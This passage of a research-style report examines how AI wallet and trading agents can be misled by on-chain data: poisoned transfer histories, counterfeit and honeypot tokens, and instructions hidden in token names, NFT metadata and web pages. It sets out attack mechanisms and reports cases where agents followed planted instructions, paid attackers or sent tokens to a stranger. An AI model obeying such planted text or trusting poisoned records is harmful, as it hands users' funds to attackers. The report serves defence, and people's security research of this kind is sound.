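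But the comparison shows only that the addresses differ. To know which one belongs to the intended recipient, the agent needs a trusted copy from outside the poisoned history, such as an address the user supplied or an allowlist entry.

Suppose a user paid a supplier 500 USDC an hour ago and now tells an agent to pay the supplier again, at the same address as last time. The agent's tool returns this invented history, with the newest record first:

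| Record | From | To | Amount | Token contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Look-alike | 500 | Counterfeit USDC |
| 2 | User | Look-alike | 0 | Genuine USDC |
| 3 | Look-alike | User | 0.01 | Genuine USDC |
| 4 | User | Supplier | 500 | Genuine USDC |

An agent that takes the newest outgoing payment would choose record 1 and pay the attacker. If the tool first removes tokens with the wrong contract address, the agent would choose record 2 and still pay the attacker. If the tool also removes zero-amount transfers, the agent would correctly choose record 4. An agent that takes the newest transfer in either direction would choose record 3 even after both checks.

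An agent can filter out false transfer records with a fairly simple rule, which is to accept only outgoing transfers of a positive amount of a genuine asset. Under Dau and colleagues' definitions, this rule would exclude all eleven subtypes, because a stranger normally can't move a positive amount of a genuine token from someone else's wallet without an approval. The rule depends on a reliable list of genuine contracts, which may be missing for a new token. It also fails after the first mistake. Once an agent has really paid the look-alike address, that payment passes every check and becomes the precedent for the next one. People make this error too. One victim sent two payments of about $2 million to an attacker within ten blocks, or a couple of minutes on Ethereum.

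Many tools shorten addresses for readability, often to the first four and last four characters. In the Ethereum data, the most common type of look-alike address matched exactly those eight characters and appeared in 17.4 million attempts. A model that receives the shortened output sees the same text for the supplier and the attacker, and it can't compare the whole addresses because the middle characters are missing. To make a payment, it has to find the full address elsewhere, and a search of the history would return both candidates.

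The filtering in wallets and explorers may not protect an agent either. An agent that reads event logs directly gets every record, including those an explorer would hide, unless its developer adds a filter.

All of this is inference from how the records work. Ghosh (2026) comes close to testing it in *Proof-Gated Signing*, which uses scripted thefts on a simulated blockchain. In one set of scripts, the proposed transaction pays a look-alike address. A Claude Opus 5.5 reviewer, shown the user's task and the decoded transaction, stopped three of five such payments. It also stopped three of five payments to an attacker's ordinary address, so the resemblance made no visible difference, although five cases of each are too few to rule one out. An allowlist stopped all ten. In separate trials, two live agents ignored a fake invoice that contained a poisoned address.

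These results cover cases where someone has already proposed the wrong address or it arrives in an invoice. Ghosh's scripts set the wrong recipient before the reviewer saw the transaction, and no agent had to pick one from a poisoned history. The reviewer missed two of the five wrong payments, which suggests that a second model is a weak safeguard against this error.

The security vendor PolicyLayer's *What is Address Poisoning?* calls agents "particularly vulnerable" because they may take recipients from transaction history. The risk is plausible, but whether agents are more vulnerable than people depends on how the developer built the lookup. An agent with a fixed address book may never consult its history, while one that treats the newest record as the right one could choose the wrong address whenever an attacker's record is the newest. The human rate of one in 10,000 can't be used to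 estimate the rate for either agent.

Agents that trade or pay often may also attract more attacks. Tsuchiya and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.7 between the number of stablecoin transfers a victim had made and the number of attacks it received. A busy agent makes many such transfers, and anyone can easily see its regular payments.

### Why a filter for instructions finds nothing

Some defences against indirect prompt injection scan the text a tool returns for anything that resembles an instruction to the model. These filters miss a poisoned transfer history because it contains no such text. Each false record consists of two addresses, an amount, a token and a time, just like an honest record. The harm comes from the agent's assumption that any address in its history is one it trusts.

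Nothing in the record of a tiny transfer is false, so checking it against the chain would confirm it. Even a zero-value record accurately reflects what the genuine contract logged, although the victim had no part in the transfer. A counterfeit token's name could also carry an instruction, but the deception works without one.

Tsuchiya and colleagues built a detector that identifies the attack by comparing pairs of transfers in a wallet's history. It looks for a tiny, zero-value or counterfeit transfer involving one address soon after a real payment to another address with the same first three and last four characters. On addresses that other researchers had labelled, it found 5,681 of 5,845 look-alikes and flagged no legitimate addresses. More than half of the misses involved a harmless transfer that resembled poisoning, such as a victim's own zero-value test payment.

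An agent's software could run a similar comparison before each payment, but if it relies on resemblance alone, it will raise false alarms for very active wallets. Seven matching characters allow 16⁷ (about 268 million) combinations. If a wallet has dealt with r addresses, the chance that at least two of them match by coincidence is roughly 1 − e^(−r²/(2 × 16⁷)), which reaches 50% at about 19,290 addresses. Few people will pay that many recipients, but an agent that handles payments for a business might.

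A false record can also mislead an agent in later sessions if the agent saves what it learned from it. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026), a survey of threats, describes how an attacker could plant false "learned experiences" through transaction data that an agent's memory system indexes. The survey covers this as a possible cause of bad trades and does not report a theft. The same could happen with a recipient's address. If an agent saves the look-alike as the supplier's address, later sessions may find only the saved note, without the zero amount or counterfeit contract that could have raised suspicion.

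## What happens when an agent deals with airdropped or counterfeit tokens?

Address poisoning uses tokens mainly to put false records in a wallet's history. Tokens can also cause losses directly, because the creator writes both the text a token displays and the code that runs whenever someone transfers it. The text may lead an agent to believe something false about the token, or the code may prevent the agent from selling even when it knows the correct price.

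| Token | What it can do to an agent | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Airdrop that advertises a reward | Lead it to a site or contract that takes a payment or an approval | Deception by data |
| Counterfeit of a known token | Win a search by symbol, or pass for the real asset in a balance | Deception by data |
| Token with manufactured trading | Inflate a portfolio total, or make a bad purchase look popular | Deception by data |
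| Honeypot, which people can buy but not sell | Trap the money spent on it | State effect |
| Token whose owner can raise the transfer fee | Take most of the proceeds of a later sale | State effect |

A reliable list of addresses can expose a counterfeit. It takes a look at the code, or a trial sale, to find a honeypot.

### Airdrops that advertise a reward

Sending tokens to strangers works much like junk mail. *SoK: On the Security of Non-Fungible Tokens* (2023) reports on a collection called Lets Walk, whose creators sent NFTs to people who had not asked for them. The NFT description contained a phishing link that offered a free NFT as bait.

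Such a link may lead to one of the fake "claim" functions that drainers use to take ether. Hu and colleagues, who tested the 39 browser wallets and add-ons, also searched for contracts with any of 17 function names that scammers are known to use, such as "ClaimRewards", and kept only those that took money and gave nothing back. They found 7,049 such contracts, to which victims had lost more than $15.5 million in 36,019 transactions. In *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (2024), functions with airdrop themes accounted for 74.2% of the losses from this type of scam, and functions posing as wallet features, such as a security update, accounted for the rest.

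The bait can also be a genuine token. In May 2026, 38 contracts posing as giveaways or staking programs from Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchains, made more than 380,000 transfers of LINK, Chainlink's real token. Almost all of the transfers happened on two consecutive days. A filter for counterfeit tokens would let them through. All 38 contracts also had source code marked "verified" on Etherscan, a label an agent could easily mistake for an endorsement. Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) found the campaign while measuring how concentrated LINK ownership is, and describe it in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*.

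As with a drainer's other lures, an agent with a general instruction to earn a return is probably the most exposed, but an agent that only reports balances might still repeat the offer to its user. None of these studies tested such an airdrop on an agent. The closest evidence comes from the ScamWorld experiment, in which browsing agents often went along with scams that asked for a payment.

### Counterfeits and searches by symbol

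*Tracking Counterfeit Cryptocurrency End-to-end* (2020) divides counterfeits into exact copies of a token's name or symbol and near-copies such as "USDT New", which look like a new version of the original.

Even counting only exact matches, tokens that copy a popular token's name are extremely common. Hu and colleagues compared the token contracts deployed between January and November 2024 with the token lists of large exchanges and found 210,307 that had the name of a widely traded token but a different address. They treated all of these as potentially malicious, so the figure may include some jokes and coincidences.

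When a user tells an agent to buy ARB, the agent's search tool must choose among all the contracts that use that symbol. Some wallets already handle this badly for people. TokenPocket's search, for example, returned a list of names without addresses. If an agent's tool did the same, the model couldn't tell the entries apart. Ranking the matches by trading volume would usually put the genuine token first if it is popular, but a counterfeiter could fake enough trades to outrank a small one.

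Counterfeit tokens can also harm an agent that never buys them. If an agent sells a service for 100 USDC and its payment tool checks only the symbol of the token it receives, a customer could pay with 100 units of a worthless token with the same symbol, and the agent would deliver the service. This is an inference from how tokens work, and none of these studies reports such a theft.

An agent may not be able to detect a counterfeit token by reading its code, because the code can be ordinary. *Why Is My Transaction Risky?* (2025) grouped NFT contracts by bytecode and examined one group of 1,426, of which 96% had scam labels. Most were direct copies of an old reference contract from OpenZeppelin, a respected publisher of contract code, so an agent that reviewed one would find a standard NFT contract. If the agent instead blocked every contract with the same bytecode, it would also block the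 few dozen in the group that had no scam label.

### Tokens that nobody else can sell

On 11 October 2022, a Telegram channel told its subscribers to buy a token called VAULT, promising a quick rise in price. The token's creator had deployed it that morning, along with a liquidity pool (a contract that holds two assets and swaps one for the other at a price set by their ratio). VAULT's code delivered tokens only to buyers on a list of four accounts, which the creator had funded. The creator had also traded the token back and forth to make it look active.

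After the announcement, 33 addresses spent about $1,589 on VAULT and received nothing. The four listed accounts then traded enough to produce a convincing price rise and crash, and the channel advertised a gain of 2,000%. About four hours after the announcement, the creator emptied the pool and used the money to launch another token with the same trap.

Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, reconstructed this case and tested how typical it was. They collected 3,677 promotions from 83 Telegram channels, dating from May 2021 to January 2025 and almost all for tokens on BSC. Their program, HoneyCheck, copied the state of the chain at the moment of each announcement and simulated a purchase, an approval and a sale. It then repeated the test with delays of up to ten minutes before the sale. Honeypots made up 71.5% of the promotions, which involved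 1,492 separate honeypot tokens.

| What happened in the simulation | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The sale failed immediately | 983 |
| The sale worked at first but failed after a delay of up to ten seconds | 191 |
| The approval needed for a sale failed | 112 |
| The buyer lost more than 90% on the purchase | 180 |
| The seller lost more than 90% on the sale | 26 |

A tool that tests tokens by simulating a purchase and an immediate sale would pass all 191 of the tokens with a delay. Their creators may have added the delay for that reason.

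The organisers made a profit on 99.3% of the honeypot promotions, about $7.1 million in total. Of the other participants, 86.3% lost money, with an average loss of $111. These rates describe tokens promoted as a chance of fast profit, so they are weak evidence about tokens in general, but they may be relevant to an agent that looks for opportunities in Telegram channels.

An agent might treat past sales as proof that it could sell a token later. It would have found plenty of sales in the honeypot promotions, because the organisers' own accounts made 92.6% of them by value. The number of different sellers would have been a better clue. More than a third of all the promotions on BSC had five sellers or fewer, while fewer than a tenth had five buyers or fewer.

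Fees are harder to judge because some legitimate tokens also charge them on transfers, which is why Cernera and colleagues set a high threshold of 90%. If the code lets the owner change the fee, the owner can keep it low while people buy and then raise it. An agent that checked the fee before buying would have accurate information and still lose its money. HoneyCheck tests a token at only one moment, so it can't detect a change made after the purchase. Cernera and colleagues acknowledge this gap for a similar trick, in which the owner blocks individual buyers once they have bought.

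### Manufactured demand

A token's promoters can cheaply manipulate its price and trading volume, even though these look more objective than its name. In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, Mongardini and Mei (2025) collected data in October 2024 on 34,988 meme coins, which are tokens that draw their value from jokes and online attention. Three months later, 707 of them had more than doubled in price, and 584 of those (82.6%) showed at least one suspicious sign.

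The most common sign counted in that figure was that ten holders owned more than 30% of the supply, which makes manipulation easier but doesn't prove it. By the researchers' counts, 311 of the coins, or 44%, showed direct evidence of manipulated trading.

Most of those 311 involved wash trading, in which the same people buy and sell a token repeatedly to make it look popular. On a typical day of wash trading, volume rose to more than 18 times the previous day's level, yet the median volume was only $830. A single account was responsible in about half of the cases. Sites such as DexScreener, which tracks newly launched tokens, use volume to rank them.

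In the other method, a manipulator raises the price by making a small purchase from a nearly empty pool. The median amount spent was $54, and half of these purchases raised the price by more than 500%. At such prices, one coin had a market value of $151 billion on paper but almost no money in its pool. Of the 47 coins supposedly worth more than $1 billion, more than half had less than $1,000 available to pay sellers.

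### How one airdrop distorts a portfolio

Suppose an agent's wallet holds 1,000 USDC, and a stranger has sent it 10,000 units of a token called GIFT. The only pool for GIFT contains 200 USDC and 20 GIFT, so the quoted price is 200 ÷ 20 = $10. An agent that multiplies price by balance values the airdrop at $100,000.

If the agent tried to sell, each unit would push the price down. A common type of pool keeps the product of its two reserves constant, which gives this payout before fees:

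payout = USDC in the pool × GIFT sold ÷ (GIFT in the pool + GIFT sold)

Selling the whole airdrop would return 200 × 10,000 ÷ 10,020, or $199.60. The pool can never pay out more than the 200 USDC it holds, whatever price it quotes.

Now suppose the user has told the agent to put no more than 1% of the portfolio into any one trade.

| How the agent values GIFT | Value of GIFT | Portfolio total | 1% limit |
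|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted price × balance | $100,000.00 | $101,000.00 | $1,010.00 |
| What the pool would pay | $199.60 | $1,199.60 | $12.00 |
| GIFT is a honeypot | $0.00 | $1,000.00 | $10.00 |

If the agent uses the naive total, a limit meant to keep each trade small allows it to spend all its real money in a single trade. The agent would be applying its rule correctly to a false number, without ever having interacted with GIFT. Even $199.60 is optimistic, because whoever funded the pool may withdraw the money before the agent sells.

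Professional analysts run into the same problem. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) measured the investment results of 11 projects built around AI trading agents. They had to cap some token prices because on-chain trades had produced extreme outliers. Their method used daily balances and couldn't distinguish an airdrop from a purchase. An agent that reviewed its own history using daily balances might conclude that it had chosen to buy GIFT.

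Some experimental evidence suggests that such errors spread. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) interfered with individual parts of AI trading agents, including their market information and portfolio records. Small changes to a single part could lead an agent to bet far too heavily on a few assets and suffer large losses. The tests used stock market data, so they support the general mechanism but don't show how often airdrops would trigger it.

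### A test against manipulative bots

*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents built to cope with manufactured demand. Copy trading means automatically repeating the trades of a wallet that seems to do well. Manipulators exploit it by building an impressive record for a wallet, buying a new coin early through several hidden accounts, and selling when the copiers buy.

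The researchers gathered the trading records of 6,000 meme coins on Solana and wrote detectors for four kinds of bot:

- Bundle bots buy in the same block as the coin's launch, from accounts that appear unrelated to its creator.
- Sniper bots buy within the next five blocks, or about two seconds.
- Bump bots repeatedly buy and sell identical amounts to keep a coin visible.
- Comment bots post generic hype on the coin's page.

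Three agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then assessed the wallet to copy, the coin and the timing. They received the detectors' results, price charts, comments and worked examples of good reasoning. The system combined their answers to predict whether the wallet's trade would make money.

On later trades held back for testing, the wallets it selected earned an average of 14% per coin, and someone copying them would have earned about 3%. Copiers earn less because each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. No other method tested gave copiers a positive average return. XGBoost, a standard statistical technique, was slightly better at ranking trades by their chance of profit. The same three agents without the worked examples ranked them worst.

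The 3% return is thin, and it became a loss of about 6% without the agent that assessed the coin. The researchers replayed old trades, so no manipulator could adapt to the system. They also admit that their detectors struggle when a creator spreads hidden purchases over a longer period. The result suggests that agents can cope with some manufactured signals if people first tell them what to look for, but it doesn't cover counterfeits or honeypots.

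Resisting manipulation may also conflict with making money. Coins with bump bots or comment bots tended to reach higher peaks, so an agent that optimizes only for profit might buy a coin because somebody is manipulating it.

### Do agents inherit the filters that people use?

Wallets and trading sites protect people with lists of approved tokens, spam filters and warnings. The lists can be very good. The core team of PancakeSwap, a large exchange on BSC, reviews additions to its token list. Cernera and colleagues tested 967 tokens on that list with HoneyCheck and found no honeypots.

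Warnings are much less consistent. When Hu and colleagues tried the 17 known scam function names, 24 of the 39 products flagged all of them and 15 flagged none. Twenty-nine products gave no warning about payments to known phishing addresses. Three flagged every address in the test, while the other seven caught an average of 8.56% and missed every address reported in the previous two months.

Services that check for honeypots also miss many of them. On 1,859 tokens that earlier researchers labelled honeypots, Honeypot.is flagged 87.1% and GoPlus 59.6%, compared with 90.2% for HoneyCheck. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two commercial services because they check a token's current state, often after its creator has emptied the pool. Still, Mongardini and Mei used GoPlus to find 28 honeypots among their 707 coins, so the true number may be higher.

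Labels also change without notice. A public collection of Etherscan's address labels, which Liu and colleagues used, held 29,945 entries on 5 August 2026 and 173 fewer four days later. An agent could get different answers about the same address in the same week.

Whether these protections help an agent depends on where it gets its data. As with transfer histories, a wallet's display filter doesn't help an agent that reads the chain directly. ElizaOS, the agent toolkit, inserts wallet balances and prices into the model's prompt, according to Yu and colleagues. *Eliza* (2025), which describes the toolkit, lists a key for the market data service Birdeye among the settings its Solana plugin requires, so an agent that gets its prices there also gets whatever filtering Birdeye applies. The toolkit's trust check on swaps could stop a bad purchase, but it wouldn't correct a portfolio total that already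 includes a worthless airdrop. Outsiders can't tell which of these protections a working agent has, because its plugin settings are usually private.

An agent could be better than a person at noticing security warnings. Mongardini and Mei complain that DexScreener and a similar site, GeckoTerminal, put important warnings at the bottom of the page, where hurried buyers miss them. Software that receives the same warning as a data field can check it every time, if the developer requests the field and the model gives it enough weight.

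Developers could also restrict an agent to an approved token list. This would keep out most counterfeits and honeypots, but it would also rule out much of what current trading agents do. Yu and colleagues examined the holdings of ten agent projects, and all ten had at least one token with a market value below $10 million among their largest positions. ElizaOS's developers said they were targeting small meme coins because information about them spreads unevenly. Strict lists are therefore easier to adopt for agents that make payments or trade major assets than for agents that look for new tokens, which face the greatest risk.

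## Can token names and NFT metadata give an agent instructions?

A counterfeit token's name can mislead an agent about the token. The same field could instead contain an instruction to the agent, which the model might follow. Researchers and wallet companies have repeatedly warned about this kind of indirect prompt injection, but nobody has documented a theft that began with an instruction in on-chain text. The closest real cases come from ordinary web pages, where attackers already hide instructions meant to make agents pay them in cryptocurrency.

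### From the contract to the model's context

The invented NFT "Harbour Lights" has the description "A harbour at night". Its contract returns a link to a file. An indexer downloads the file and copies the name and description into its database. When the user asks what is in the wallet, the agent's balance tool queries the indexer and gets back structured text that includes the description. The surrounding software puts that text into the model's context, and the model writes its answer. The indexer, balance tool and surrounding software don't have to interpret the description, so each can pass it along unchanged.

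A token's name takes a shorter route, because the contract returns the name itself. The ERC-20 standard sets no maximum length for it.

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *solana-skill* (2026) is a security audit of a real skill that could expose an agent to instructions hidden in token data. A skill is an add-on with instructions for using certain tools, and this one was for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. It collected token symbols, metadata and transaction history from two data services, Helius and Jupiter, and could also send and swap tokens. It inserted the outside text directly into its own logic, and potentially into the agent's prompt, without marking where that text began or ended. The skill failed the audit, whose finding concerns its design rather than an actual attack.

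A developer can intervene at several points along the way:

| Stage | Possible treatment of the text | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or linked file | None, because the creator controls it | The creator may be the attacker |
| Indexer | Shorten long fields; drop assets that look like spam | The agent's developer doesn't control it, and an agent that reads the chain directly bypasses it |
| Tool | Drop fields the task doesn't need; take names from a trusted list of contract addresses | Lists leave out new tokens |
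| Model's context | Label the text as a stranger's words | The model may disregard the label |

Removing the text before it reaches the model is the most reliable option, because the model can't follow instructions it never receives. An agent that pays a supplier in USDC needs the token's contract address and the wallet's balance, but not a description, and the tool can supply the symbol from its own list. Removing the text is harder when the user wants to know what an NFT depicts, or when an agent is looking for new meme coins, which it has to judge mostly by their names and jokes.

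Shortening a token's name or symbol leaves less room for an instruction, but a brief one may still fit. It can also help a counterfeiter, because cutting "USDT New" to four letters would leave "USDT", the exact symbol of a popular token.

Filtering for suspicious wording has a different drawback, since it can remove legitimate information. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, a survey by Mao, Wang and colleagues, points out that a filter might remove a headline about a market crash just when an agent needs it. Token names probably pose the same problem, since a joke token's name can easily read like an order to buy it.

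Labelling keeps all the information but depends on the model. On Chrome for Developers (2026), Google warns developers of browser agents that even a trustworthy site's tools can return malicious instructions in text that other people wrote, such as user comments. It adds that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself, because language models are probabilistic.

### What the warnings rest on

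Mao and colleagues list token names, contract descriptions and transaction memos among the places where an attacker could plant instructions for a financial agent. They consider token metadata and the Ethereum Name Service "particularly vulnerable". They cite one source in that passage, *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025), which proposes a system for verifying that an agent's payment is authentic and matches what its user intended. Acharya evaluates the system qualitatively and does not report an experiment on token names.

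The survey's evidence table makes the support look stronger than this. It lists Acharya as direct evidence that an injected prompt can lead to a signed transaction, and defines direct evidence as a confirmed incident, a proof of concept or an experimental demonstration. The survey's discussion of incidents also mentions token-metadata injection, but it mixes real events with constructed scenarios and names no theft of this kind. Mao and colleagues kept 142 works after a systematic search, so they would probably have found a well-known case.

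In the January 2026 survey of agents on blockchains, Algithami also lists token metadata as a channel for instructions, along with transaction traces, which are step-by-step records of what contracts did during a transaction. Algithami recommends that agents treat such fields only as data. The wallet company Cobo adds event logs and the values that contracts return, and gives an invented token as an example of the danger. Cobo's account is also a threat model, and the company sells a defence.

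The mechanism is credible even without a test on token names. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of attacks on the web, traces the weakness to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data, which many wallet agents also lack. The surveys are therefore probably right that instructions can reach an agent this way, but they don't show how often a given model would follow them.

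### What the AgentKit disclosure demonstrated

In April 2026, a researcher who publishes as x402warden disclosed a weakness in AgentKit, a toolkit from the exchange Coinbase for building agents with wallets. x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a test agent that sent ether to an attacker's address without asking for confirmation. The test produced confirmed transactions using real software, so it may look like proof that on-chain text can empty a wallet.

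However, x402warden's script gave the attacker's text to the agent as an ordinary user message, not through on-chain data. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about any kind of indirect prompt injection, because a model is supposed to follow its user's instructions. An agent that obeys a direct request might still ignore the same request in an NFT description. The test would better represent an attack on an agent that takes messages from the public, such as a chatbot with a wallet.

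The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each transfer moved 0.00005 ether on Base Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no real value. x402warden reports that AgentKit also exposed unlimited token approvals and commands on remote computers, but the published proof covers only the transfers.

The test did show that AgentKit, set up much as Coinbase's quickstart guide suggests, carried out a transfer as soon as the model requested one. If the model had followed a planted instruction, there would have been no further check before the transfer. x402warden also found that one of the toolkit's payment components carried an explicit warning about bypassing confirmation, while the wallet components had no equivalent protection.

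x402warden reported the problem on 24 February 2026, 13 days after Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets. By x402warden's account, Coinbase validated the finding, rated it medium severity and paid a $2,000 bounty. x402warden thought the rating too low. This version of Coinbase's response comes from the person who was disputing it, and it leaves open whether Coinbase changed the software.

In a more relevant demonstration, Ghosh tested live wallet agents on a simulated blockchain with planted instructions, including one that promoted an airdrop drainer. The agent running on Claude Haiku, the smaller of two Anthropic models, reported that it had tried to comply.

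### No documented theft

The known thefts and losses involving wallet agents seem to have come through other channels. Solana Compass' *When an AI Agent Gives Away $250,000 in Crypto* describes Lobstar Wilde, an agent meant to grow a $50,000 portfolio by trading on its own. A stranger replied to it on X with a story about needing 4 SOL for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent decided to help, but it had lost track of its earlier conversation in a crash and got the decimals wrong, so it sent about 5% of the supply of a token called LOBSTAR. The stranger quickly sold the tokens for around $40,000.

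Lobstar Wilde received the request through social media, and the blockchain only carried the payment. An NFT contributed to the theft from Grok's wallet through the effects of holding it, not through its text.

An attack through on-chain text could have happened without anyone recognising it, because to an outsider the theft would look like any other payment to a thief. The ledger records what an agent signed but not what its model had just read, and only the operator is likely to have logs of that input. Mao and colleagues note that prompt injection attacks can be hard even for investigators to reconstruct.

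An instruction in an ordinary contract's name or in a memo would stay on the chain for anyone to find, so this evidence would survive better than it does on the web. An instruction in an NFT's description is easier to cover up, because whoever runs the server can replace the file after the theft. The lack of documented cases is therefore somewhat stronger evidence against attacks through token names and memos than against attacks through NFT descriptions.

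### Hidden instructions on real web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, describes two sets of fraudulent websites on which attackers had put instructions for agents where human visitors wouldn't see them. Mascellino (2026) covered the findings for *Infosecurity Magazine* on 6 July.

One site posed as documentation for a Python library. The attackers filled it with search terms so that an agent would find it while working on a programming problem. Its hidden text presented a $3 licence key as the solution to an error. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether to the attackers' wallet, and the site would then generate a fake key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the site could also cheat people. Zscaler linked it to ten code repositories that led to similar sites.

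The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency portfolios, at a slightly different web address. It contained hidden instructions for models to treat that address as DeBank's authoritative home and rank it first in answers, but no request for payment. An agent that complied could have sent its user to the fake site, even if the agent had no wallet.

Zscaler then built its own agent and tested both sites with 26 language models. When the agent had a payment tool and no spending limit, four of the models paid for the fake key. These were two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini, all now older models. The agent ran in a sandbox, so no real money moved.

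The results for the fake DeBank site depended on what else the agent had read:

| Material given to the agent | Models that trusted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official DeBank site | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, without the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler found real websites targeting agents, but the payments happened only in the company's own tests. The attacker's wallet had received money, which Zscaler suggests may have come from earlier attacks, though every amount was larger than the site requested. The report therefore documents real attempts against agents but no agent that lost money, so Zscaler overstates the results when it describes them as "measurable real-world impact".

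Both sites in the attack repeated their false claims in structured metadata, which helps search engines interpret a page. Zscaler suspects that some agents give this metadata more weight than ordinary text. Token names and descriptions also usually reach an agent as structured fields, so a wallet agent might give them too much weight as well, though nobody has measured this.

The DeBank result also supports the familiar remedy of giving an agent a token's verified contract address, since no model fell for the fake site when it had the genuine one for comparison. The address could help an agent reject a false claim about which token is genuine, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from following an unrelated instruction in the same field.

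Attackers may have started with web pages because more agents browse than hold wallets, and because one page can target both people and agents. The attackers Zscaler described had to manipulate search results and wait for an agent to arrive, but on a blockchain, anyone can send an airdrop to a chosen wallet. If wallet agents become common, that could make on-chain text more attractive to attackers.

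### When a model mistakes an attacker's data for metadata

An attacker can also misuse a text field without planting an instruction in it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that a model mistakes for trustworthy information about a record, such as who sent a message.

Their definition of agent data injection starts by dividing a model's context into instructions from the developer and user, trusted data that the tool itself generated, and untrusted data that outsiders wrote. An email's sender field is trusted because the mail service fills it in, while the body is untrusted. The attacker can write only in the untrusted part. In ordinary instruction injection, the model acts almost as if the attacker's text were among the instructions, whereas in agent data injection it acts almost as if the text were among the trusted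 data.

Choi and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, but it is closer to deception by data because the agent keeps working on the user's task while relying on false information.

The attack has worked on widely used products. A customer review on a shopping site led three browser agents to press a purchase button when the user had asked only for a summary of reviews. Three coding agents ran a stranger's command because they treated it as a recommendation from the project's maintainer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports they received.

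Some of these products asked for confirmation first, but that didn't solve the problem. One coding agent's confirmation request described the harmful command as the maintainer's suggestion, so the agent's mistake would have looked to the user like a reason to approve. A wallet agent that explains its own transaction could mislead the user in the same way, which is a good reason to show the decoded transaction as well.

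Choi and colleagues also tested six late-2025 models on records from calendars, cloud drives, emails, code projects, paper reviews and web pages. The attack succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases on structured records and 33% to 100% on web pages, depending on the model. In a second set of tests, they ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. The data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, but ordinary planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time.

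That gap matters for any developer who relies on filters or on the model's training. A filter designed to spot planted instructions caught 326 of 935 instruction attacks but none of the 108 data attacks. Another safeguard, which checked whether each action fitted the user's request, let 94 of the 108 through because those actions did fit.

Neither set of tests included blockchain data. The banking tasks came closest, but they accounted for only nine of the 108 attacks. Adding random tags to field names, so that an attacker couldn't predict them, cut the success rate to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a false transaction in a history it had to total. This weakness resembles the problem with transfer histories.

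The general weakness could also affect wallets. A token listing puts a contract address, which the network guarantees, next to a name and description that a stranger wrote. A model that confuses the two could lose track of the one identifier a counterfeiter can't copy. However, attackers on a blockchain have less need to confuse the model about a record's structure, because a counterfeit token's contract can log a false transfer as a separate entry in the history.

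Choi and colleagues also tried stripping special characters from untrusted fields. This reduced the attack success rate on structured records to 3% or less, but the models' accuracy on normal tasks fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. Much of that drop came from losing web links and file paths that the tasks required. A token symbol needs neither, so a wallet tool could probably clean symbols this way with little harm. An NFT's description might lose a genuine link, but links in unsolicited NFTs are often bait.

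### What toolkit makers tell developers

Several companies now supply their tools with instructions that warn about on-chain text. The exchange OKX publishes skills for trading agents, including one that follows the purchases of successful traders. In the copy on Cursor Directory's *onchainos skills*, OKX tells the agent to treat all output from its command-line tool as untrusted, because token names, symbols and other on-chain fields come from third parties and must not be interpreted as instructions. Agent Trust Hub found a similar warning in OKX's skill for looking up tokens, which fetches names, symbols and descriptions from the exchange's data service.

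According to Gen Agent Trust Hub's *solana-dev* (2026), the Solana Foundation's skill for developers instructs agents to ignore any directives in on-chain data, account metadata or program logs. The skill also prohibits them from asking for or storing private keys, and leaves signing to the user's own wallet.

The data company Helius, whose service supplied the OpenClaw skill that failed its audit, publishes guidance for combining its tools with OKX's. Helius repeats the advice to distrust all OKX output. It also says agents should not trade automatically on signals from successful traders, but should present their analysis and let the user decide. If the user checks the trade, this rule can limit the damage even when the model has been misled.

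These warnings take almost no effort to add, and there is some reason to expect them to help. In the ScamWorld experiment, a one-sentence reminder about scam websites sharply reduced the number of payment scams that deceived the agents. None of the toolkit makers gives comparable figures for warnings about token names, and the audits looked for warnings in skills without testing whether models heed them.

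A warning also sits in the same context as the text it warns about, so the model has to use judgement to tell them apart. Cobo tries to avoid relying on that judgement by putting a separate program between the model and the wallet's key. The program checks only the proposed transaction's contract address, function and inputs against preset rules, including an allowlist, and never reads token names or the model's reasoning. Cobo also supplies verified contract addresses so agents don't have to rely on a model's memory, which may be wrong even without an attack.

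An instruction in a token's description could lead an agent to make a very bad trade through an exchange contract it is allowed to use. Cobo is therefore a little too optimistic in concluding that an injected instruction can succeed only if the malicious destination is already on the allowlist.

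## What part did a membership NFT play in the theft from Grok's wallet?

On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X got a trading bot to send them about 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000, from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Most accounts of the theft mention an NFT. The bot would reportedly do more for the wallet because the wallet held this NFT, though the evidence for that is thinner than most of the news coverage suggests. The order to pay came in a post on X, and nobody has reported an instruction in the NFT's name, description or image, so the theft is not the missing real-world example of an attack through NFT metadata.

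### Who controlled the wallet?

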